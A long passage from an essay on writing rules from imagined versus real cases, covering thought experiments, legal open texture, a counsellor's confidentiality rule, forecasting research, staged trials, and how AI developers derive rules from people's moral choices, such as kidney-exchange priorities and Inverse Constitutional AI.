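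Dowding thinks the lesson of an imagined case carries over best when it depends on the case's structure rather than its story. In an example from David Estlund, one doctor can operate on a patient and another can sew her up, but either would harm her by acting alone. The same structure appears wherever two people can help only by acting together, whoever they are.

Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond is harder to extend to new cases. Singer compares a passer-by who could save the child but would muddy their clothes with people who could give money to the world's poor. But if a child were drowning in the pond every day, it might be better to persuade the neighbours to build a fence. Singer discusses several such differences himself, and a duty to give depends on his further arguments as well as the pond case.

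### Learning from real cases

Furman argues that philosophers should use real cases as well as imagined ones. A real case contains everything that affected what happened, including any support factors that nobody would have thought to imagine. Novels are more detailed than trolley problems, but Furman thinks they carry the same risk, because the novelist also decides what to leave out.

One of her examples is Thomson's violinist case, another analogy for pregnancy, which treats the woman as a container for a separate person. Elselijn Kingma's work on the biology of pregnancy challenges that picture, since an early foetus is embedded in the woman's tissue. This may or may not change the verdict on abortion, but inventing more variants of the violinist case would not have raised the question.

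Furman answers two objections. The first is that a philosopher might get the same benefit by imagining more variants, as Frances Kamm does with trolleys. Furman replies that the variants still depend on what the philosopher can think of. The second is that any description of a real case leaves things out. Furman accepts this, but points out that we can check the description against what happened. A counsellor who wonders whether the bus driver had seen a doctor can ask his sister, whereas she could only make up an answer about an imagined driver.

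Besides being rare and hard to compare, real cases have the disadvantage of reaching people by particular routes. Courts have much experience with rules made from the cases that happened to reach them.

### Open texture in law

Lawyers have long known that rules have to be applied to cases nobody foresaw. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave one explanation in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one, because nobody had a reason to settle it. Waismann called this open texture. People can reduce ordinary vagueness by drawing a line, such as a minimum height for "tall", but open texture remains however many lines they draw, because something they never considered may still turn up.

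H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. In a 1958 essay he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that lawmakers can't avoid such doubts because they don't know every combination of facts that will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has probably not considered whether to give up some of that quiet so children can drive electric toy cars, and has to decide when the first toy car arrives.

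The counsellor's rule allows disclosure to prevent "likely" harm, but she never decided over what period the harm must be likely. She had no reason to notice this when she imagined a stabbing planned for Friday. The period matters for the bus driver with blackouts. Suppose he has a 0.5% chance of crashing on any given day because of a blackout. A crash tomorrow is very unlikely, but over 190 school days the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.995¹⁹⁰, or about 61%. The rule therefore forbids disclosure if she considers only tomorrow, but allows it if she considers the whole school year.

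A rule can also go wrong when its words are clear. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, asked about patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it would disturb nobody.

Frederick Schauer analysed such failures in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is based on a feature, such as being a vehicle, that usually goes with what the rule is meant to prevent, such as noise or danger. The connection is imperfect, so the rule covers some harmless cases, such as the memorial (over-inclusiveness), and misses some harmful ones, such as a very loud radio (under-inclusiveness). Schauer thought that every rule has both faults to some extent. If people set a rule aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose, they are following the purpose, and the rule itself has no effect on what they decide.

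### Vivid cases and bad rules

Judges often make rules while deciding actual cases, and in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argued that this can make the rules worse. The troubles of the people in front of a judge are vivid and urgent, so she may assume that future cases will resemble theirs. If their case is unusual, she will write a rule that suits it and fits the others badly. An unrepresentative mix of imagined cases creates the same problem.

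A decision about confidentiality shows how this could happen. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

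The duty may well be right, but the court was looking at a threat that had come true. Patients who make threats and then do nothing rarely give anyone a reason to sue, so if 50 patients make similar threats and one carries out the threat, the courts will probably hear only about that one. A legislature can gather evidence about the other 49, although legislators also react to vivid cases.

### What courts and legislatures do

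A court usually has to decide a case even if the people who wrote the rule did not foresee it. One option is to apply the rule's words in their ordinary sense and leave any changes to the legislature. In 1919 the United States Congress made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined "motor vehicle" to include any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. A man named McBoyle was convicted under this law for transporting a stolen aeroplane. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1931 because "vehicle" ordinarily suggested something that moves on land, and people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

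A court can also interpret a rule according to its purpose. In 1985 California's legislature limited the duty from the Tarasoff case to cases where the patient had communicated to the therapist a serious threat against an identifiable victim. Some years later, a patient told his father that he was thinking of harming his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. The father told the therapist, and the patient then killed the boyfriend. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeal court held that a report from a close family member could count as a communication from the patient. This served the law's purpose of protecting victims, but the therapist learned how far his duty might extend only after the killing.

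### Choosing what to do when the case arrives

A counsellor who faces an unforeseen case has the same options as a court, and may also be free to set the rule aside and judge the case herself. If she applies the rule as written, she can decide quickly, and clients can predict what she will do. She is also less likely to be swayed by anger or fear of a lawsuit. But she will sometimes do harm that the rule's author would have wanted to prevent.

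The counsellor can prevent some of that harm by consulting the rule's purpose, if she knows what it is. But a confidentiality rule has at least two purposes, preventing injuries and letting clients speak freely, and they conflict in exactly the cases where she needs help. In the bus driver's case, preventing injuries probably matters more, because dozens of children are at risk. Another counsellor might reasonably worry that the driver's sister, who came for help, will never confide in anyone again.

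If she uses her own judgment, she can take account of everything she knows, including that the sister might persuade him to stop driving. But doing so also brings back the verdict noise that the rule was supposed to reduce. People change their minds about close cases, and they may act differently when they have something to lose. Two clients with the same problem might get different answers depending on which counsellor they see.

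The harm done by letting people depart from a rule depends on how often they do so wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule gives the wrong verdict in 10 of every 100 cases. Counsellors who may depart from it whenever they disagree correct eight of those errors, but they also wrongly overrule it in 15% of the 90 cases where it was right. That leaves 2 old errors and adds 13.5 new ones, for a total of 15.5, so the clinic would do better if everyone followed the rule. If counsellors wrongly overruled it in only 5% of those 90 cases, the total would be 6.5, which is fewer errors than the rule makes alone.

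The clinic could instead allow departures only in cases with some important feature that the drafters did not consider. Suppose 20 of the hundred cases are unfamiliar in this way, and the rule is wrong on six of them and on four of the other 80. If counsellors are no more careful than before, they correct 80% of the six errors, which leaves 1.2. They also wrongly depart from the rule in 15% of the 14 unfamiliar cases where it was right, which adds 2.1. With the four errors on familiar cases, the total is 7.3, fewer than if counsellors followed the rule everywhere or departed from it freely.

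| Policy | Errors per hundred cases |
|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 10 |
| Depart whenever the counsellor disagrees, with 15% wrongly overruled | 15.5 |
| Depart only in unfamiliar cases, with 15% wrongly overruled | 7.3 |

The advantage depends on the rule erring mostly in unfamiliar cases, which is plausible if the drafters did their work well, and on staff recognising those cases. A counsellor who dislikes a verdict can nearly always find something new about the client, so the clinic might ask her to name the feature and get a colleague to agree that it matters before she departs from the rule. That takes time, which she has with the bus driver but may not have with a client who has bought a knife. If she also writes down what she decided and what happened afterwards, whoever next revises the rule will have a real case to work from.

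## How reasoning about cases compares with empirical testing

A counsellor who records what happened after each difficult decision has begun to test her rule against outcomes as well as judgments about cases. Her clinic could also try the rule on real clients before adopting it permanently. The clinic might learn more from such a trial than from imagining more cases, depending on which part of the rule is in doubt.

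A policy rule has a value part, which is a judgment about what counts as a good result, and a factual part, which is a prediction of what following the rule will bring about. The counsellor's rule allows disclosure without consent if telling someone would help prevent serious and likely harm. Its value part is the judgment that preventing a serious injury justifies breaking a confidence. Its factual part includes the predictions that counsellors can recognise dangerous clients, that somebody will act on a warning, and that most clients will keep confiding in counsellors who sometimes disclose.

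Testing can check these predictions. On the invented figures used earlier, a counsellor who disclosed every suspicion would prevent about four attacks for every 58 confidences she broke. A clinic with good records could replace those figures with real ones, and might find that she would prevent one attack, or ten. But no measurement can settle whether preventing four attacks is worth breaking 58 confidences. Somebody also has to choose what to measure, and a clinic that counts only injuries treats lost trust as unimportant.

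Results can still affect values indirectly. A counsellor may think confidentiality nearly sacred because she believes clients would otherwise stop talking. If a trial found that clients who hear about the exceptions to confidentiality talk just as freely, she would lose that reason and might reconsider. A colleague who values confidentiality for its own sake could accept the same finding without changing his view.

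### How well people predict results they have only imagined

Someone who relies on imagined cases for the factual part of a rule is making a forecast, and researchers have compared many such forecasts with what happened. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), nearly 10,000 online workers alternated between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes under 18 different arrangements, including payments for points, payments to charity and comparisons with other people's scores. The researchers told 208 academics the results for three of the arrangements and asked them to predict the other 15.

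The average of the academics' forecasts correlated with the results at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and averaging just five people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. Choosing the right expert helped much less. Highly cited academics were no more accurate than others, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Students and online workers made larger errors in predicting the amount of effort, but they ranked the arrangements as well as the academics did.

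A very crude rule might also have achieved the correlation of 0.77. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) drew a line through the three results that the academics had seen, assuming that people respond only to pay. The line's predictions were at least as accurate as the typical academic's. The academics overestimated the psychological influences they study. For instance, they expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce effort by 71 points, but it reduced effort by only 25.

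Bowen reanalysed four other sets of forecasts, and the table compares their averages with the results. Three of the sets concern nudges, which are small changes, such as reminders or new wording, meant to influence behaviour.

| What behavioural scientists predicted | Average forecast | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a nudge | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
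| Extra people per 100 who did what a nudge encouraged, in 126 trials | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology study would replicate | 54% | 32% |

In all three sets about nudges, assuming that the nudges had no effect gave smaller errors than the scientists' forecasts. Experience with trials seemed to help a little, but even the most experienced group overestimated the effects. Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrated on the nudge and forgot the work schedules, moods and weather that also affect whether people go to the gym. A drafter who imagines a client from a short description could make the same mistake.

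Predicting "no effect" for every nudge is a useful check on optimism, but it can't help anyone choose between two nudges, because it ranks them equally. The evidence on whether forecasters can rank nudges correctly is mixed. The gym and flu results come from megastudies, which are large field experiments that test many treatments at once on the same outcome. Katherine Milkman, who led both megastudies, concluded with her colleagues that forecasters could not predict which of the 53 gym programmes would work best. Collins (2022) argues in *Megastudy scepticism* that this conclusion was premature. Each forecaster saw only three programmes, and some programmes received as few as five forecasts from a given group. The trial was also too small to distinguish most of the programmes from one another.

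The flu megastudy was a fairer test, because forecasters predicted the results of all 22 text messages. Collins reports that ordinary people's forecasts correlated with the measured vaccination rates at 0.6, while those of the scientists who designed the messages did not correlate. Neither group identified the most effective message, which said that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Collins also reports that the scientists underestimated the average benefit by about a quarter, whereas Bowen calculates that they predicted twice the actual benefit. With only 24 scientists, a few extreme guesses could account for the difference, and Bowen's estimate of their error is very imprecise.

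When 162 social scientists traded bets on whether published experiments would replicate, ten of the twelve studies they rated highest did so, compared with four of the twelve they rated lowest. This suggests that informed people can often tell a strong idea from a weak one, even when they misjudge the size of the effect. They have more trouble predicting behaviour than opinions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that academics were better than the public at predicting how various messages would affect beliefs about climate change and support for policies. But when predicting how the messages would affect a task in which people could have trees planted, neither group did better than simple rules such as "no effect".

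A forecast can fail even when a good argument supports it, as happened with free rides to vaccination sites. Free rides seemed likely to help because people who live further from a site are less likely to get vaccinated, and small inconveniences often stop people from doing what they intend. The White House arranged free rides in 2021 but did not evaluate the results. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 3.66 million pharmacy customers in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*. About 5.1% of those who received no message got a COVID-19 booster within 30 days, and reminders raised this by about one percentage point. Adding a free return trip to the reminders made no measurable difference, although both experts and ordinary people had predicted that it would be especially effective.

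Commercial websites provide many more such surprises. Companies routinely show a proposed change to a random half of their users and compare the two halves. Ron Kohavi, who ran this work at Microsoft, reported with colleagues that only about a third of the changes tested there improved their intended measure. At Bing and Google, where engineers had already made most of the easy improvements, the share was closer to 10% or 20%. Somebody had thought each of these changes worth building. The tests don't show whether the measure was the right one, because a change can lead people to click more without making them better off.

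### Forecasts by language models

A drafter might hope that a language model would forecast better than a person, since it is trained on far more research than anyone has read. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. Memorized results therefore do not seem to explain its accuracy. However, these experiments measured survey answers, and a confidentiality rule depends on what clients and counsellors do.

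Wen and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between published and unpublished work in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas for improving an AI system would score better in tests, and let it look up earlier papers. It was right about 77% of the time on ideas from papers published after its training data ended, and 64% of the time on new, unpublished ideas. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may have come from differences between the two sets of ideas. On a smaller set about language technology, the system also scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%.

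Newer models may well do better than these. A clinic can use them, like the academics' forecasts, to decide which versions of a rule to test in a trial. It has less reason to use them instead of a trial, because no model's training data covers its own clients and staff.

### Learning by thinking

Forecasting is hard partly because forecasters lack facts that the answer depends on. But people often fail to notice what follows from facts they do have, and thinking can correct that without new observation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking, which includes explaining something to oneself, drawing analogies, imagining how a scene would unfold, and reasoning from premises to a conclusion. People can learn something new from what is already in their minds, she argues, because they have limited time and memory and don't work out in advance everything they could know.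 They have to construct an answer when a question calls for it.

Someone who knows their home well may never have thought about how many windows it has. They can find out by imagining a walk through the rooms and counting. The result is new to them and probably correct, but only because they remember the rooms accurately. If a builder bricked up a window this morning, counting carefully from memory won't reveal it.

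Reasoning about cases is especially good at exposing contradictions. Galileo gave an example in 1638, when he attacked the view that heavier bodies naturally fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at four, and someone ties them together. The slower stone should hold back the faster one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than eight. The view therefore leads to two conclusions that can't both be true.

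Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed, apart from the effects of the air. The contradiction in his thought experiment shows only that at least one assumption is false, and an opponent could reject a different one than Galileo did, such as the assumption that two stones tied together count as a single body. Nobody could have worked out how fast stones fall from the thought experiment either. Galileo had to roll balls down slopes and time them to learn that.

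Philosophers disagree about how thought experiments produce new knowledge. As Sartori explains, John Norton holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. On his view, people can learn about the world only by observing it or by reasoning from what they have observed. A thought experiment involves no new observation, so it can go wrong only through a false premise or a faulty inference. James Robert Brown thinks that some thought experiments, including Galileo's, are more than arguments and let the mind grasp a law of nature directly, somewhat as the eye sees an object. Sartori objects that we know how eyesight works and why it sometimes fails, but have no comparable account of how the mind could perceive laws.

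Other philosophers take a middle position. Tamar Gendler thinks that picturing a situation can teach us something that a list of propositions would not. This is psychologically plausible, because a counsellor who pictures the bus driver's sister in her office may notice a worry she would have missed from the rule alone. Sartori replies that people also make up their mental pictures, so they still need a reason to trust what they find in them. His objection applies to the factual content of an imagined case, but less clearly to the verdict, because for value judgments there may be nothing further to observe.

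Norton's view is useful whether or not it covers every thought experiment. A drafter can write out the argument behind an imagined case and sort its premises into value judgments and predictions. In the bus driver case, the value judgment is that children's lives matter more than keeping one confidence. The predictions are that the driver will black out again and that his employer will take him off the road. The drafter can test these predictions separately.

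The forecasters who were wrong about free rides could have used a better argument. Milkman and colleagues point out that cash rewards had already failed to raise vaccination rates in the United States, and that anyone who needed transport could have spent the cash on it. If transport had been a major obstacle, the cash should have helped. This argument is easier to find once the result is known, but its premises were all available beforehand. The forecasters therefore went wrong partly because they didn't reason from evidence they could have had.

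The counsellor can use the same method on her clinic's policies. Suppose one policy requires staff to report any likely danger to children, and another forbids them to pass on anything a client says about a relative. The two policies would conflict if the bus driver's sister came in. The counsellor can find this problem in a minute by imagining the visit, whereas a trial would reveal it only when a similar client came in.

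### Rare failures and new settings

Waiting for failures is a slow way to learn about rare ones. Suppose that a clinic applies a rule on *n* occasions, drawn at random from the mix it will meet in future, and sees no failure. The bound given earlier for a single rule fixed in advance then becomes

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

with 95% confidence. The table applies it to a clinic that has 300 occasions a year on which a counsellor considers disclosure.

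| Occasions without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | about five weeks |
| 300 | 1% | one year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ten years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | a century |

If the rule leads to a death on one occasion in 10,000, the clinic has only a 26% chance of seeing such a death in its first ten years. A hundred clinics that used the same rule and shared their records could together reach 30,000 occasions in a year, but about three people would probably have died by then.

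The bound also holds only if the clinic learns of every failure. A counsellor who keeps silent about a danger may never hear what happened. If the clinic learns of only half of all failures, a clean record over *n* occasions is compatible with a failure rate of 6/*n*. With an imagined case, we can examine a rare disaster without waiting for one to happen. The case can show that a rule would permit the disaster, but not how often it will happen.

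An effect common enough to measure may still be smaller than it first appears. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a median effect of 0.25 for a large set of original studies and 0.10 for the repetitions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some decline was inevitable, because the researchers repeated only studies that had reported a positive result. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, warn of a similar problem in trials that compare many treatments. The best result usually reflects chance as well as the quality of the treatment, so they advise adjusting it downwards. A drafter who tests ten versions of a rule on the same held-out cases and keeps the best has the same problem.

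Trials comparing nudges also need tens or hundreds of thousands of people because the effects are so small, and Duckworth and Milkman add that researchers can randomise messages more easily than laws. A clinic has a stronger reason not to run such a trial, since it can't randomly decide whether to warn someone whose former partner has bought a knife.

A rule that succeeds in a trial may still fail elsewhere. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that a trial shows only that a policy worked there, on those people. To expect it to work here, we also need to know that the policy can play the same causal role here and that the necessary support factors are present, like the oxygen a match needs in Furman's example. In one of Cartwright's examples, a large trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved children's results, and California then reduced class sizes across the state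 with disappointing results. California needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms at once, and had to hire many teachers with little training or experience. Tennessee had no such shortage, so its trial, though sound, could not reveal this problem.

This problem seems to be widespread. *Generalisability* describes work by the economist Eva Vivalt, who collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of aid programme. Someone who used one study to predict whether a similar programme would help or harm elsewhere would typically have been right about 61% of the time. Collins applies the point to megastudies, which researchers run because results from different settings are hard to compare. If settings matter that much, the intervention that works best in one gym may not work best in another.

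Evidence from the field can still carry over better than forecasts do. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) sent text messages about COVID-19 boosters to patients of a Californian health system and analysed the results for 314,824 of them. Messages inviting patients to "claim" their dose had raised uptake of the first vaccinations in an earlier trial in the same health system, and they worked again. Two other groups of messages did not do detectably better than a simple reminder: those that had made people in an online experiment more willing to get a booster, and those that scientists and ordinary people had favoured when forecasting the results.

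The earlier trial involved similar patients and a similar vaccine, so the new setting was fairly close to the old one. Even so, the messages that researchers had picked from stated intentions or forecasts didn't carry over to it. The gap between stated intentions and actual vaccinations resembles the gap between imagined and real moral choices.

### Judging methods by their results

The two methods have different faults, so a standard for choosing between them would help. In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, Thagard (2009) proposes judging methods of reasoning by how well they achieve their goals, rather than by whether they cohere with what people already believe. He shares Harman and Kulkarni's worry that reflective equilibrium is unreliable. His alternative is to identify a practice, list rival ways of carrying it out, decide its aims, measure how well each rival achieves them,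 and adopt the best.

He illustrates this with patients who have chest pain from blocked arteries. Doctors might operate, insert a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open), prescribe drugs, or wait and watch. The aims include longer life, better quality of life and perhaps lower public spending. Clinical trials can then show how well each treatment serves these aims, so nobody needs to ask whether the choice of treatment fits the doctors' considered judgments.

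Thagard argues that reasoning should aim for understanding and practical importance as well as reliability. He could spend an afternoon confirming that every object in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, and his conclusion would be reliable but useless. Doctors who look for hidden causes make more mistakes than people who only note regularities, but their search also led to the discovery of viruses.

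Thagard's proposal works well for the factual part of a rule. A clinic could ask two committees to draft confidentiality rules using different methods and predict the consequences, then compare the predictions with what happened. After a few rounds, it would know which method produced better forecasts. The value part is harder, because someone first has to decide what the practice is for. In the medical example, people may disagree about how much an extra year of life is worth, and trials can't settle the disagreement. They would probably argue about it by comparing cases, which is close to the method he wants to replace. Reflective equilibrium therefore still has a role in choosing the aims, but it can't show that a policy will achieve them.

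The table sets out how the methods compare for a drafter.

| | Reasoning about imagined cases | Testing on real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes per case, and no client is at risk | Months or years, many clients, and some harm if the rule is bad |
| Coverage of rare cases | Can reach any case that somebody thinks of, but gives no idea of its frequency | Shows how often common cases occur, but needs about 3,000 occasions to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% |
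| Access to values | Direct, since the verdicts express what people value, though they may be noisy or mistaken | Indirect, by correcting the factual beliefs behind a value |
| Protection against self-deception | Weak, because the drafter supplies both the cases and the answers | Stronger if she fixes the measures and predictions in advance, but weaker if she chooses them afterwards |

The last row matters because self-deception is hard to notice. The academics DellaVigna and Pope surveyed wrongly expected highly cited forecasters to be more accurate. A written prediction makes such errors visible, but an imagined case rarely does, because the person who is wrong about what a client would do also decides what the imagined client does.

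### A combined procedure for the confidentiality rule

A clinic can use each method where it is stronger. The plan below assumes eight sites that together have about 300 difficult occasions a year.

1. Separate values from predictions. The drafters write down what they want the rule to achieve and how much they would give up for it. They then list what the rule assumes about clients, staff and the police.
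2. Settle the values with imagined cases. Several people judge the cases separately, in different orders, and look for contradictions between the rule and the clinic's other policies. They give most of their attention to rare disasters, which no trial will reach in time.
3. Record forecasts. Five or more people each predict how many disclosures there will be, how many will prove needless and how many clients will leave. The clinic averages the forecasts and also writes down what it would expect if the rule changed nothing.
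4. Try the rule on old files. Staff who don't know how each case ended apply the rule to it, and a colleague then compares their answers with what happened. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, although old files often lack the facts that the rule asks about.
5. Introduce the rule at two sites chosen at random. For the first six months, a counsellor who wants to disclose without consent consults a colleague first, unless the danger is immediate. The clinic decides in advance what would make it stop, such as two needless disclosures in a month.
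6. Review the real cases and revise the rule before using it at the other six sites.

The clinic can't randomise warnings, but it can randomise less dangerous parts of the policy. For example, it could give half its new clients a full explanation of when counsellors may disclose and the other half the current short leaflet. If about 80% of clients normally return for a third session, a trial with 400 clients in each group would measure the difference to within about five or six percentage points. It would detect a serious loss of trust but could easily miss a small one. Clients who return may also say less than before, so the clinic would need to ask counsellors about that separately.

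The review in the last step has to include cases where the counsellor kept silent. Suppose a year had 40 disclosures and 260 silences. The clinic could examine all 40 disclosures and a random sample of 60 silences, following up what happened as far as the clients allow. Even if none of the 60 was a mistake, the 3/*n* bound would still allow an error rate of up to 5%, or roughly a dozen wrong silences in the year. Complaints alone would probably have revealed few of them.

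When the review finds a mistake, the drafters need to know which part of the rule caused it. If a counsellor warned the police and they did nothing, the prediction that they would act was wrong, and the clinic might look for someone else to tell. If everything happened as predicted and the staff still regret the result, they should reconsider the value judgment and the imagined cases behind it. The revised rule will need new cases of both kinds. Before the other six sites adopt it, someone should check that they have what made it work at the first two, such as a colleague who is free to consult at short notice.

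## Writing rules for AI systems from imagined cases

A clinic can try its rule at two sites before the other six adopt it, but a company that releases an AI system may apply a new rule to millions of conversations at once, including many that nobody there foresaw. Developers therefore rely heavily on imagined cases. Some collect people's verdicts on these cases and use a computer to fit a rule to them. Others write a specification, or constitution, of the rules and values they want the system to follow, and then invent cases to test it.

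### Weights learned from choices

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. Each question described a car that had to harm either its passengers or some pedestrians, and the researchers varied who the people were and what the car had to do to spare them. Other researchers used the answers to train programs that predict the choices of individuals and groups, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues describe in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

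Critics object to basing policy on such a survey because a popular preference can still be unjust. The cases are also a poor sample of what cars will encounter. Respondents know exactly who will die, whereas a real car has only uncertain estimates and may be able to brake instead. The answers don't show what a car should do in the far more common case where slowing down a little would make a collision less likely.

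Choosing between patients who need a kidney is less contrived. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. Computer programs arrange the swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and much of Europe. In the United States, a committee sets the priorities. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes an earlier project that learned priorities from the public instead.

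The researchers first asked 100 online workers which characteristics of patients ought to matter in deciding who gets a kidney. The most popular answers were age, healthy or unhealthy habits, and general health. The researchers gave each characteristic two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

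A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, then turned the choices into scores. It assumes that each profile *i* has a score *p*ᵢ such that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

A computer finds the scores that best fit everybody's choices together. The table gives them, with the highest set to 1.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
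| Rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.012 |
| Drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

For example, the model estimates that people choose a 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drinks about 60% of the time (0.103/0.173), if both are otherwise healthy.

The matching program maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. Suppose one patient-donor pair can swap with either of two others, but not with both. Either swap would produce two transplants, including one for the first patient, so the program chooses between the other two patients by score. If these are the young heavy drinker and the older light drinker, it chooses the young one every time, although about 40% of answers would favour the older one.

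Freedman wanted the rule to reflect this disagreement. In her version, whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program randomly draws a set of weights for age, drinking and cancer from a distribution fitted to the survey, then uses them to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. In simulations, the patients who received kidneys stood higher in these rankings on average than under the fixed scores, and the number of transplants did not fall. But the program was designed to satisfy the same rankings that Freedman used to judge it, so some improvement was almost certain. Because the weights are drawn at random, the program can also treat two patients with identical profiles differently. Someone might defend that as giving people with minority views their share of influence, though it may be hard to explain to the patient who loses out.

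Neither version covers patients unlike those in the survey. The fixed scores don't include a 50-year-old or someone who has one drink a day, so a programmer would have to choose a value between the ones in the table. The rule also doesn't account for how long a patient has waited or whether anyone depends on them, because the eight profiles didn't include those features.

### What the weights leave out

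Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans to find out how people reach such decisions. They asked which features mattered, presented three choices, each between two patients, and asked for reasons. Two of the choices came from Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, where participants often changed their answers to those two.

Half the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more weight in one range than in another. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Features also interacted. Two people thought dependent children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

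Many programs that learn moral preferences use a linear rule, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a program learns from choices between patients with one dependant and patients with none, and gives a dependant the same weight as five extra years of life. It will then treat the difference between four dependants and one as worth fifteen years. A survey respondent who cared only whether a patient had any dependants would give that difference no weight. The program could match all of that person's choices in the survey and still mispredict their choices when patients have several dependants.

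The reasons people gave matter for new cases too. Some valued waiting time as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long a patient had suffered, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons usually favour the same patient, so a program might learn the same weight from all three groups. But if a patient has waited eight years in fairly good health, only the fairness of serving people in order clearly favours that patient.

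Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. A program that records only the final choice misses these changes and doubts. However, people may invent reasons after choosing, and the interviews do not show how much accuracy a linear rule loses by ignoring the reasons people give. A simple rule may still be the best that a small survey can support.

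A developer might skip the survey and ask a language model to decide. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same choices that people had faced in three earlier studies, including the 28 pairs from the kidney-exchange survey. The models generally agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or drinking, but some disagreed when the patients differed only in number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependants.

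Larger differences appeared when features conflicted. On the eight profiles, people generally gave age more importance than drinking, whereas many of the models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other details. People were more flexible, and by the scores in the table, they would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer about two-thirds of the time. A developer who checked a model only on cases that differed in one feature would have missed much of this disagreement.

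The models were also more decisive than people. In 14 simple choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models'. This is partly because the comparison is between a crowd and a single system, and one person asked repeatedly would also vary less than a crowd. But if a hospital used one model for every patient, that model's choices would replace the crowd's more varied ones. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it in many of the cases, but the models rarely did. Offering "I need more information" instead made little difference for most models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

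Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the accuracy of a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice. The test used the same people and three features as the training, so it gives no evidence about how the models would handle a patient with some other important feature.

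### Principles extracted from preferences

People can more easily discuss a rule in words than a set of weights. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction, from judgments to principles. They started with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer somebody had preferred. Their algorithm has five steps:

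1. Show a language model one pair at a time, with the person's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group the principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group at random.
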